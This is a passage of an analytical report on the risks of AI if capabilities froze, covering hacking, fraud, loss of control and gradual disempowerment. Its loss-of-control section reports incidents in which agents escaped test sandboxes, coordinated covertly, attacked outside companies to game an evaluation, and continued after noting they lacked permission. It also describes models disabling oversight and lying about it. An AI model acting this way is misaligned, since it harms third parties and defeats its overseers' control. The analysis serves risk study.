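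This makes the flaw-stock model less reassuring. An intruder who has stolen an employee's password may not need a flaw in any program. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that the supply of undiscovered flaws will eventually run out, but suggests that AI-assisted intrusions may remain a big problem for a long time and could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* is therefore persuasive about the early years of a freeze, but the fact that today's models strain today's defences doesn't show that they would still do so after defenders had decades to adjust. The paper proposes that defenders train AI agents to attack copies of real systems in sealed environments, and use the results to build better defences. This remedy would also work better in a freeze, because its lessons would stay useful for much longer against attackers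 whose models no longer improved.

### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is harder to defend against than attacks on software, because programmers can't fix people's gullibility with an update. Even if people learn to recognise a trick, others who have never seen it grow up or go online for the first time every year.

Lohn and Jackson modelled an attacker who sends N deceptive emails to an organisation. If each recipient falls for the message with probability c, and each message alerts the defenders with probability r, the chance of fooling at least one person without alerting anyone is

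[1 − (1 − c)^N] × (1 − r)^N

Sending more emails makes it more likely that someone falls for one, but also that someone reports one. With generic messages that fool 3% of recipients, the attacker's best chance of success was 28%. With AI-written messages as convincing as carefully tailored ones, which fool 30%, that chance rose to 84%. It fell back to 28% when the defenders' software caught a quarter of the messages. Defenders can therefore undo most of the attacker's gain without making anyone less gullible, at least in a large organisation. A pensioner at home has no security team and no colleagues to report the same message.

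Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals were using AI to run romance scams and create false identities, and its 2026 report includes a network of fake dating apps. Defenders have used AI too. Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. These cases don't show whether AI increases victims' total losses.

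The most durable defences work even when nobody recognises a fake. A company can require a second employee to confirm any large payment by ringing a number already on file, and a bank can delay unusual transfers. Yet according to the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A freeze would give the rest time to adopt it. Faked voices and messages would become cheaper and more common, but the best ones would not become much more convincing.

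### The likely course over thirty years

The risk would probably rise at first. At their recent pace, open-weight models would match the best closed ones at hacking within about seven months, long before everyone had repaired the flaws such models can find. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations in June 2026 to act in "months, not years".

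After those first years, the risk to well-maintained software should fall far below its 2026 level and stay there, if makers check new code before releasing it and users receive fixes automatically. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. For software that nobody maintains, the risk would hold steady or rise as attacks became cheaper, until the owners replaced it. Fraud could rise or fall, since it depends more on the habits of banks and companies than on the models.

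The risk is more likely to fall than rise over thirty years, because each repair lasts and attackers get no better model to defeat it. The remaining harm would be mostly theft, extortion and espionage. These can ruin people and businesses, and an attack on a hospital can kill, but they fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

A legal halt could leave software more exposed to attack if governments also withdrew the strongest existing models. Criminals would keep any open-weight copies they had already downloaded, while software maintainers who obeyed the law might have to use weaker models to look for flaws.

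## Loss of control over AI agents at today's level

In a loss of control, the best-known fear about AI, AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them, and nobody can reliably correct them. Unlike biological attacks, hacking and fraud, this does not require a person who wants to do harm. The extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems become and remain more powerful than humanity.

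### Which steps of a takeover need stronger AI

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the bluntest statements of the takeover argument. MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at the level of the best humans, that AI beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. It expects them to cause human extinction.

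That prediction is explicitly about superintelligence. MIRI thinks AI will reach that level partly because computers are so fast. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists. Like Byrnes's argument about plateaus, this is a reason to doubt that a long freeze would happen.

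Some parts of the argument apply to existing systems all the same:

| Step towards a takeover | Does it need better AI than that of December 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI systems do things that nobody intended | No, existing agents sometimes do |
| They persist for a long time despite obstacles | Partly, since groups of agents have kept going for days |
| They evade the people who oversee them | Partly, since agents have escaped notice for weeks |
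| They keep running when people try to stop them | Probably |
| They overpower humanity | Yes, on MIRI's account |

A freeze would therefore rule out the ending that MIRI predicts, unless millions of human-level systems could do together what a superintelligence could do.

Prominent warnings from 2026 also concern future systems. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10% and accused AI companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". His forecast, like Evan Hubinger's, covers whatever companies build in those ten years, so neither figure is an estimate of how dangerous the models of 2026 would be if nothing replaced them.

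In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that existing AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. They use that term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To cause such a loss, an AI system would have to carry out long plans, evade oversight and resist countermeasures, in combination in the real world. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. Experts disagree about whether future systems will get much further.

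### The incidents of July 2026

Five months later, two companies disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

The more serious case happened at OpenAI during a test of how well several models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, METR later found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

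The agents were trying to cheat. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it said that they had been "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account from August, reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They carried on needlessly because they had read that the test also checked how people arrived at the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

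The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company then stopped the tests and locked away the model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI had missed the significance of the warning signs for about seven weeks. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what those messages meant.

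The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, so they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published harmful software in a public library, which removed it about an hour later, after it had run on 15 real systems. The newest of the three models stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real, while the oldest recognised this and kept going.

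Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support that conclusion, though it is also convenient for the company that trained the models. False instructions explain much less of what happened at OpenAI, where some agents noted that they were attacking an outside company without permission and continued anyway. One agent paused over this, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part.

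OpenAI called its incident a warning shot and said that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". By Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, neither company lost control, because people stopped the agents and repaired the damage at a bearable cost. But the incidents weaken one reason Bengio and colleagues gave for their reassuring judgement, that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods. By July, a group of agents had kept an intrusion going for over a week.

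### Amodei's warning about a swarm

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a possible worse version of the OpenAI incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

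Amodei's warning depends on further progress. He described a swarm with "greater *capabilities* but a similar level of *misalignment*", and he based his dates on the accelerating pace of AI development. He had in mind the period from March to September 2027, so if his timing is right, a freeze starting in December 2026 would stop the models before they became that capable. They would still be closer to that level than the models in the July incident were, because companies have released stronger ones since then. The damage he feared was an economic disaster, far short of extinction, and he expected it to grow beyond that only if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

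Security experts cited in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about how much a swarm of AI agents could do. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today" by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the idea and the reality.

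Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that every AI agent in a swarm needs a model and a good deal of computing power, whereas the hijacked devices in an ordinary botnet cost their controller almost nothing to run. A company can cut off access to its own model, and somebody has to pay for the computing if the model is open-weight. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

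In a freeze, that constraint would weaken every year. If the cost of running a model fell to a tenth, the money that paid for 700 agents would pay for 7,000. OpenAI also expects open models to become about as capable as the agents in its incident soon, and no company could switch those models off. A swarm might also fund itself with stolen money or run on stolen computing power. A harmful swarm could therefore become more likely even though the individual agents were no better. But defenders would have the same models and fewer flaws to repair each year, which is the main reason to doubt that such a swarm could keep control of much of the internet for long.

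### More copies and wider permissions

Whether a model can do serious harm depends partly on where people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues name three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model that goes wrong as a customer service chatbot can insult people, while the same model in charge of cloud computing accounts could start new copies of itself. All three factors can still change if AI stops improving. Companies that can no longer compete by building better models would have more reason to compete by giving existing models more to do.

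People would probably also check the models less. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Ten years of mostly reliable service would give many more people a favourable attitude. (Society could also lose influence slowly as it hands over decisions, without any system disobeying anyone.)

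Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one hospital's system is down on any given day, and the other hospitals can help. If the failures all come from a shared flaw that the same event triggers everywhere, every system fails on the same day. The average failure rate is the same, but over thirty years there would be about eleven days on which no hospital's system worked. Buying from several suppliers may help less than hoped, because Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

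Having something in common can make a group of agents more wasteful. In a small experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between services. Groups wasted less when each agent's input included a different number than when all nine agents got the same number. In two of the models, the agents chose each service about equally often overall in both conditions, so the difference in waste came entirely from whether the agents shared a number.

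### Groups of agents with the same model

Two larger studies from 2026 compared one agent with a group, using the same models for both. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how many patients' lives to risk to save money. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

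With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the two next most capable models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Someone could not have predicted how a model's teams would behave on one task from how the model behaved alone, or even from how its teams behaved on the other task.

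Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents caught about 24 points more cases than teams. Accounting for those three behaviours shrank the difference to about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news task less well.

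Letting the agents chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document on the safety of the whole system and put one agent in charge of it, with permission to change anyone's work. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and earlier research had already found a gap on its two programming tasks, so it can't show how common such gaps are. The single agent is also a debatable standard, since the task had no correct balance between money and lives.

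The remedy, an agent with authority to intervene anywhere, would help with the problem in the sepsis task, where teams did harm because agents kept too strictly to their own assignments. But in the OpenAI incident, agents went far beyond their assignments, and an agent with such broad authority could make that problem worse if it went wrong itself.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) covers 77 scenarios in which AI agents act for users who compete for a computing budget, places in a queue of software changes, appointments at a full clinic, or a say in a group order or booking. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The separate agents did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, for example, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single coordinator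 and 30% when each user had a separate agent.

As the number of agents in a team rose from 4 to 16, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop. The OpenAI and Qwen models also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per trial. Opus 5 never did this. Trials with such interference usually had better overall results, so a company that looked only at those results might not object.

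Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this without a better model. At the clinic, three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. One told the agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments. But the remedies differed from one setting to the next, so people would have to find a new one for each new use.

Both studies show that a fixed model's behaviour can change a great deal when people change the number of copies and the way they work together. Neither study involves agents that resist human control, and most of the failures in *Worse Together* come from ordinary bad organisation. Large groups can also achieve more than single agents, as Paliskara and colleagues note about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In a thirty-year freeze, companies would try many arrangements,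 and some would behave in ways nobody had seen before.

### Thirty years with the same models

Researchers would also have thirty years to study those arrangements. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. During the freeze, developers could also keep training the models to behave better, as long as the training did not make them more capable.

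Some of the gains would come quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would break into computer infrastructure. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This result favors the monitoring, because OpenAI had improved it with the incident in mind. Still, developers could keep improving their monitoring during a freeze, while the models being monitored stayed the same.

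A simple calculation shows what a fixed model is worth to testers. Suppose that a model fails dangerously in a share q of its runs. The chance of seeing no such failure in n runs is

(1 − q)^n

This chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. Testers who have seen three million runs without a dangerous failure can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. While AI keeps improving, testers have to start a new record of runs for each new model, but in a freeze the record would grow for decades.

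But if people ran a popular model a billion times a year, a failure rate just under the one-in-a-million limit would still mean almost a thousand dangerous failures annually. The calculation also assumes that models act the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, while Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of a test. A clean record for a single agent is also weak evidence about a team of nine, as the sepsis experiment showed, so each new arrangement would need its own record.

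People can learn from dangerous failures as long as they can stop them and undo the damage, as they did in July 2026. In that case a freeze makes loss of control less likely over time, because engineers would keep seeing the same faults and the models would not get better at evading the repairs. This no longer holds if companies and governments connect the models to power grids or weapons before they understand how groups of them behave, since a single failure could then kill many people before anyone intervened. Without pressure to keep up with new models, they would at least have time to test that behavior first.

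## Gradual loss of human influence without better models

AI could badly damage a society even if every system did exactly what its operators wanted. Companies could replace their staff, governments could watch citizens more closely, and people could hand over so many decisions that they had little say in how their country works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls these dangers systemic risks because they come from the combined effect of many AI systems and don't require any one of them to behave badly. They grow with adoption, which would continue in a capability freeze. But the two best-known arguments that they could end in an existential catastrophe both include steps that require better AI.

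### Kasirzadeh's chain of smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligence seizes control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe harms gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

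Her main scenario is set in 2040. AI runs much of daily life, and five kinds of harm have weakened society: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance that destroys trust, economic destabilisation and rights violations. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of fakes and propaganda have left them too distrustful to help restore order. Faults in AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

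A freeze would leave some links in this chain intact and weaken others:

| Link in the chain | What it would take in a freeze |
|---|---|
| Fakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Adoption, though experiments suggest the effect on opinions fades |
| Governments monitor citizens, who start to censor themselves | Adoption |
| Private laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens | Probably better AI, or much more automated laboratories |
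| Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 | Adoption for some office jobs, better AI for many others |
| Few new jobs appear, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves | Mostly better AI |
| A cyberattack blacks out three continents | Perhaps only existing models, but defenders would have them too |
| Markets, public trust and governments fail together | No further AI progress, but a society that is already weak |

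The economic links matter most, because mass unemployment would make all the other harms harder to bear. Existing models could already do a good deal of office work, but even Claude Fable 5.2 failed on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which covers only remote work.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but countries recovered from Covid, so the example does little to show that nobody could rebuild afterwards. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the least supported part of her argument, and without it the scenario is a terrible disaster but not an existential one.

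Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario assumes uninterrupted technical progress and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people in the scenario slide towards catastrophe without organising against it, whereas real people strike, protest and vote governments out. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society gets worse at correcting itself as the harms build up. The two disagree about whether society can repair the harms as fast as they occur.

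A small model makes this disagreement more precise. Let D be the share of its ability to cope that a society has lost, from 0 (healthy) to 1 (nothing works). AI adds new damage a each year, and people repair some of the old damage, but more slowly the weaker their society is. The change in D over a year is then

a − r × D × (1 − D)

where r is the share of the damage that a nearly healthy society repairs in a year. The repair term is largest when D is one half, where it equals r/4. If a is smaller than r/4, a society that starts out healthy reaches a level of damage it can live with. If a is larger, the damage never stops growing.

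As an invented example, suppose r is 20%, which makes the limit 5 percentage points of new damage a year. At 4 points a year, the damage levels off at about 28%. At 6 points, it reaches 55% after thirty years and 100% after about fifty. For much of that time the total grows by only about a point a year, so people might easily think the worst was over.

A freeze would probably reduce *a* eventually, because adoption can't go on forever. If *a* fell from 6 points to 4 after thirty years, damage in this example would fall back to 28%. If *a* fell only after damage had passed 72%, the society would collapse anyway. Nobody has measured *a* or *r* for any real country, so we can't use the model to estimate how likely a collapse is. It does show that a long list of harms isn't enough to support the accumulative hypothesis, because the harms also have to arrive faster than people can deal with them.

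### Institutions that no longer need people

Repair might fail if the people who wanted it lost the power to demand it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

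Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for more than a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army has pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security staff who will obey. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited how much damage they could do before dying out.

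If AI replaces people in these roles, companies pay less in wages, governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and officials have less reason to care what citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which rely on revenue such as oil money and tend to be less responsive to their people. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion.

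Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income is an obvious remedy that could make the problem worse, because citizens would depend on the state while the state would no longer depend on them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the extreme outcome, they can't afford food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them, and humanity may die out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs.

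Kulveit and colleagues say that all this could happen "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". They mean that progress could come in many small steps, not that it could stop. They say the main cause would be machines that outcompete humans in "almost all societal functions". Existing AI can't do that. It can write software and analyse contracts, but a country that used it wherever possible would still need people to repair pipes, nurse patients and take responsibility when something goes wrong.

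The limit matters a great deal because, in their own simplified model, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Wages rise because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. For example, an architect who gets her drawings done for almost nothing can take on more buildings, which need more builders. A freeze would stop automation partway through this process, and nobody knows whether that would be before or after wages peaked. Average wages could also rise while workers in particular occupations did very badly. But the extreme outcome depends on human work losing all its economic value, which would require better AI.

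People also probably don't lose their influence as soon as nobody needs their labour. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Norway remains democratic despite its enormous oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from living among workers whose cooperation the state still needs, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Both answers are reasonable, but the second suggests that well-established democracies could survive even if the state came to depend only partly on its citizens, as it would in a freeze.

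### The employment figures of 2026

If existing AI were already making people economically unnecessary, the first signs should appear in office work, and there are some. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that the main white-collar sectors in the United States, such as finance and professional services, grew steadily in the 2010s but have been losing jobs since late 2022. These sectors make up over 40% of the US economy, and they are producing more with fewer people.

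AI is only one cause of the decline. Companies were also cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, and streamlining their operations. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so AI can hardly have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it. Estimating AI's share of the job losses requires knowing how many of these jobs would have disappeared without it.

Other figures look better for workers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) relays the journalist Derek Thompson's point that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages had risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures are very far from Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which automation eliminates nearly 40% of jobs by 2040. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't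 show whether others have moved to worse jobs.

None of these figures comes close to showing that AI has weakened workers as a group. But companies adopt new tools slowly, so the figures probably reflect how they used models from 2025 and earlier, and a freeze would give them decades to find uses for much better models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out in its 2026 review of the evidence that the absence of large economic effects could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that companies are still in the early phase of investing in it before it pays off. It also notes that people have taken up AI unusually quickly, which suggests that the barriers to adoption may be lower than for earlier technologies.

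The loss of skills may matter more in the long run than the jobs lost so far. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect machines to take over. A company that hires fewer juniors in 2026 will have fewer experienced people in 2046, whether or not AI can do their work by then.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

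Surveillance is the clearest case of a harm that doesn't require better AI. Secret police have always been able to collect more than they could read. Suppose each person in a country of 50 million sends and receives 10,000 words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute could cover twelve people in an eight-hour shift, so the government would need more than 4 million readers. At ten cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), a small language model could process everything for about $24 million a year.

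The model would make many mistakes, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid can tolerate them. Kasirzadeh cites research that found people change their behaviour when they merely believe someone is watching. Democracies can be tempted too. She mentions the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against activists in Poland.

A freeze would make this easier over time, as prices fell and repressive governments got open-weight models as good as the best. But software can't yet do all the work of police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues stress that security staff can refuse orders or let a government fall. A regime that needs people to make arrests therefore has to keep them loyal. Better surveillance would help it identify disloyal staff early, which could make a dictatorship last much longer, though probably not forever.

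A freeze might weaken the leading AI companies while strengthening governments that want to monitor their citizens. The few firms that build the best models would soon lose most of their lead. Power could still concentrate with whoever owned the data centres or had the most users, but customers would have alternatives.

Experts take both dangers seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. The experts estimated that even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the centralisation of power had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, as did inequality and unemployment. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and an ordinary recession in a large economy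 can cost more than that. The survey also asked about a world in which AI development continues, so its percentages don't apply to a standstill.

### The case for AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known answer to such arguments. In a 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they say that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Deployment has several stages, each with its own speed limit. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change, which can take decades. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

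AI is often compared to electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gains came in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their factories around the motors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades too. He says of work that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

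If this is right, a freeze would make little difference for the first decade or two, because the speed of adoption already determines how quickly AI affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor say their prediction of slow change doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. The employment figures fit their view well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that Thompson accepts their view for the labour market, although he disagrees with them about other dangers.

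They call the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if existing abilities merely spread, and they don't claim that the effects will be harmless. Hardly anyone foresaw that chatbots would become companions or feed some users' delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened. Their original essay lists inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks, and says these matter far more if AI is a normal technology. On that point they are closer to Kasirzadeh than their papers' titles suggest.

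Their remedy is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it, whatever its source. Their model is computer security. When viruses began to spread over the internet, companies improved their browsers, tested their software automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. This approach worked, though it took years and teenagers brought down major websites in the meantime.

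*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that AI need not be like earlier technologies just because its effects arrive gradually. A slow change can still be a new kind of change. The logic is sound, but the reply is somewhat less persuasive if AI stops improving, because it expects the effects to be gradual only "at first", and a later acceleration would most likely come from better AI.

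A more serious weakness of the argument about speed is that slow adoption is much less reassuring about the next thirty years than about the next three. Electricity did eventually transform factories, and gradual disempowerment is slow by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends more on their claim that institutions will adapt in time than on their claim that adoption will be slow.

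That half rests on an optimistic view of how governments behave. The Knight essay concedes that policy on resilience has been "underwhelming" and blames a US government that has accumulated too many veto points and procedures. The examples also come from computer security and biosecurity, where nearly everyone wants the defence to succeed. A government that uses AI to watch its critics doesn't want them to become resilient, and a company gains nothing by giving its workers more bargaining power. In those cases, adaptation depends on who wins a political conflict.

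As Jedlička's objection suggests, people have won such conflicts before. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people then decide whether to go through. Jedlička also expects the prospect of superintelligence to cause upheaval before it arrives, as people panic, organise or fight over what it will mean. A freeze would remove much of that fear if everyone believed in it, but a technical plateau wouldn't, because nobody could be sure it would last.

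### Time to catch up, or time to become dependent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be disempowered partly because technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Thirty years at one level of AI would remove that cause. They also note that societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" against new dangers, as people did against spam, and a freeze would give these time to form. Young people could choose careers with a fair idea of what AI would still be unable to do when they were fifty. This would reduce anticipatory disinvestment, in which people invest less in human skills because they expect AI to replace them.

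But other causes would remain. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions could still lose business to one that doesn't, even if neither has better AI than before. Skills would also disappear as the people who have them retire. Someone who was 35 in 2026 would be 65 by the end of the freeze, and hardly anyone still at work would remember doing the job without AI. Once an organisation has dismissed its trained staff and rebuilt its procedures around a system, it may keep that system even if it is bad, because going back would cost too much. Jedlička lists this kind of path dependence among the mechanisms that shape how societies use technology.

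A freeze seems more likely to help in countries where people can still organise and remove their governments. Their institutions are slow but can still respond, and their economies would still need many workers. In countries where the government already represses its opponents, more time could well make things worse, because the police would learn to use the models too and citizens would have few ways to resist.

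Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure disempowerment, including AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. These would be useful to have, but the first two would probably rise during a freeze even if everything went well. It would be more informative to observe whether people can still reverse what they have done:

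| What to watch | If institutions are catching up | If dependence is hardening |
|---|---|---|
| AI outages in hospitals and public offices | Staff take over, and each outage does less harm than the last | Recovery takes longer every time |
| Systems that perform badly | Organisations withdraw or replace them | Organisations keep them for want of an alternative |
| Junior staff | Employers train them for the work that AI can't do | Hiring stays low, and nobody replaces experts who retire |
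| Strikes, protests and elections | They still change what companies and governments do | They continue, but policy no longer responds |

Officials could collect some of this evidence on purpose. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day every two years, as it already tests its emergency generators, and record which tasks its staff could no longer do. One bad result would be weak evidence, because people are clumsy when they lose a familiar tool. But if the results got worse with each test, the hospital would know that it was losing the ability to work without AI, and it would find this out while it still employed people who could teach the others.

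## Plateaus and bans as ways for humanity to survive

Some philosophers who think AI may well destroy humanity count a standstill among the few ways to survive it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the premises. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways in which each could turn out false, and call the four resulting scenarios survival stories:

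| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 1 | AI has improved quickly, and the field attracts enormous talent and money |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | 1 | Each country and company gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | 2 | AI systems and people would compete for resources and control |
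| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity | 2 | Every safeguard sometimes fails, and small risks add up |

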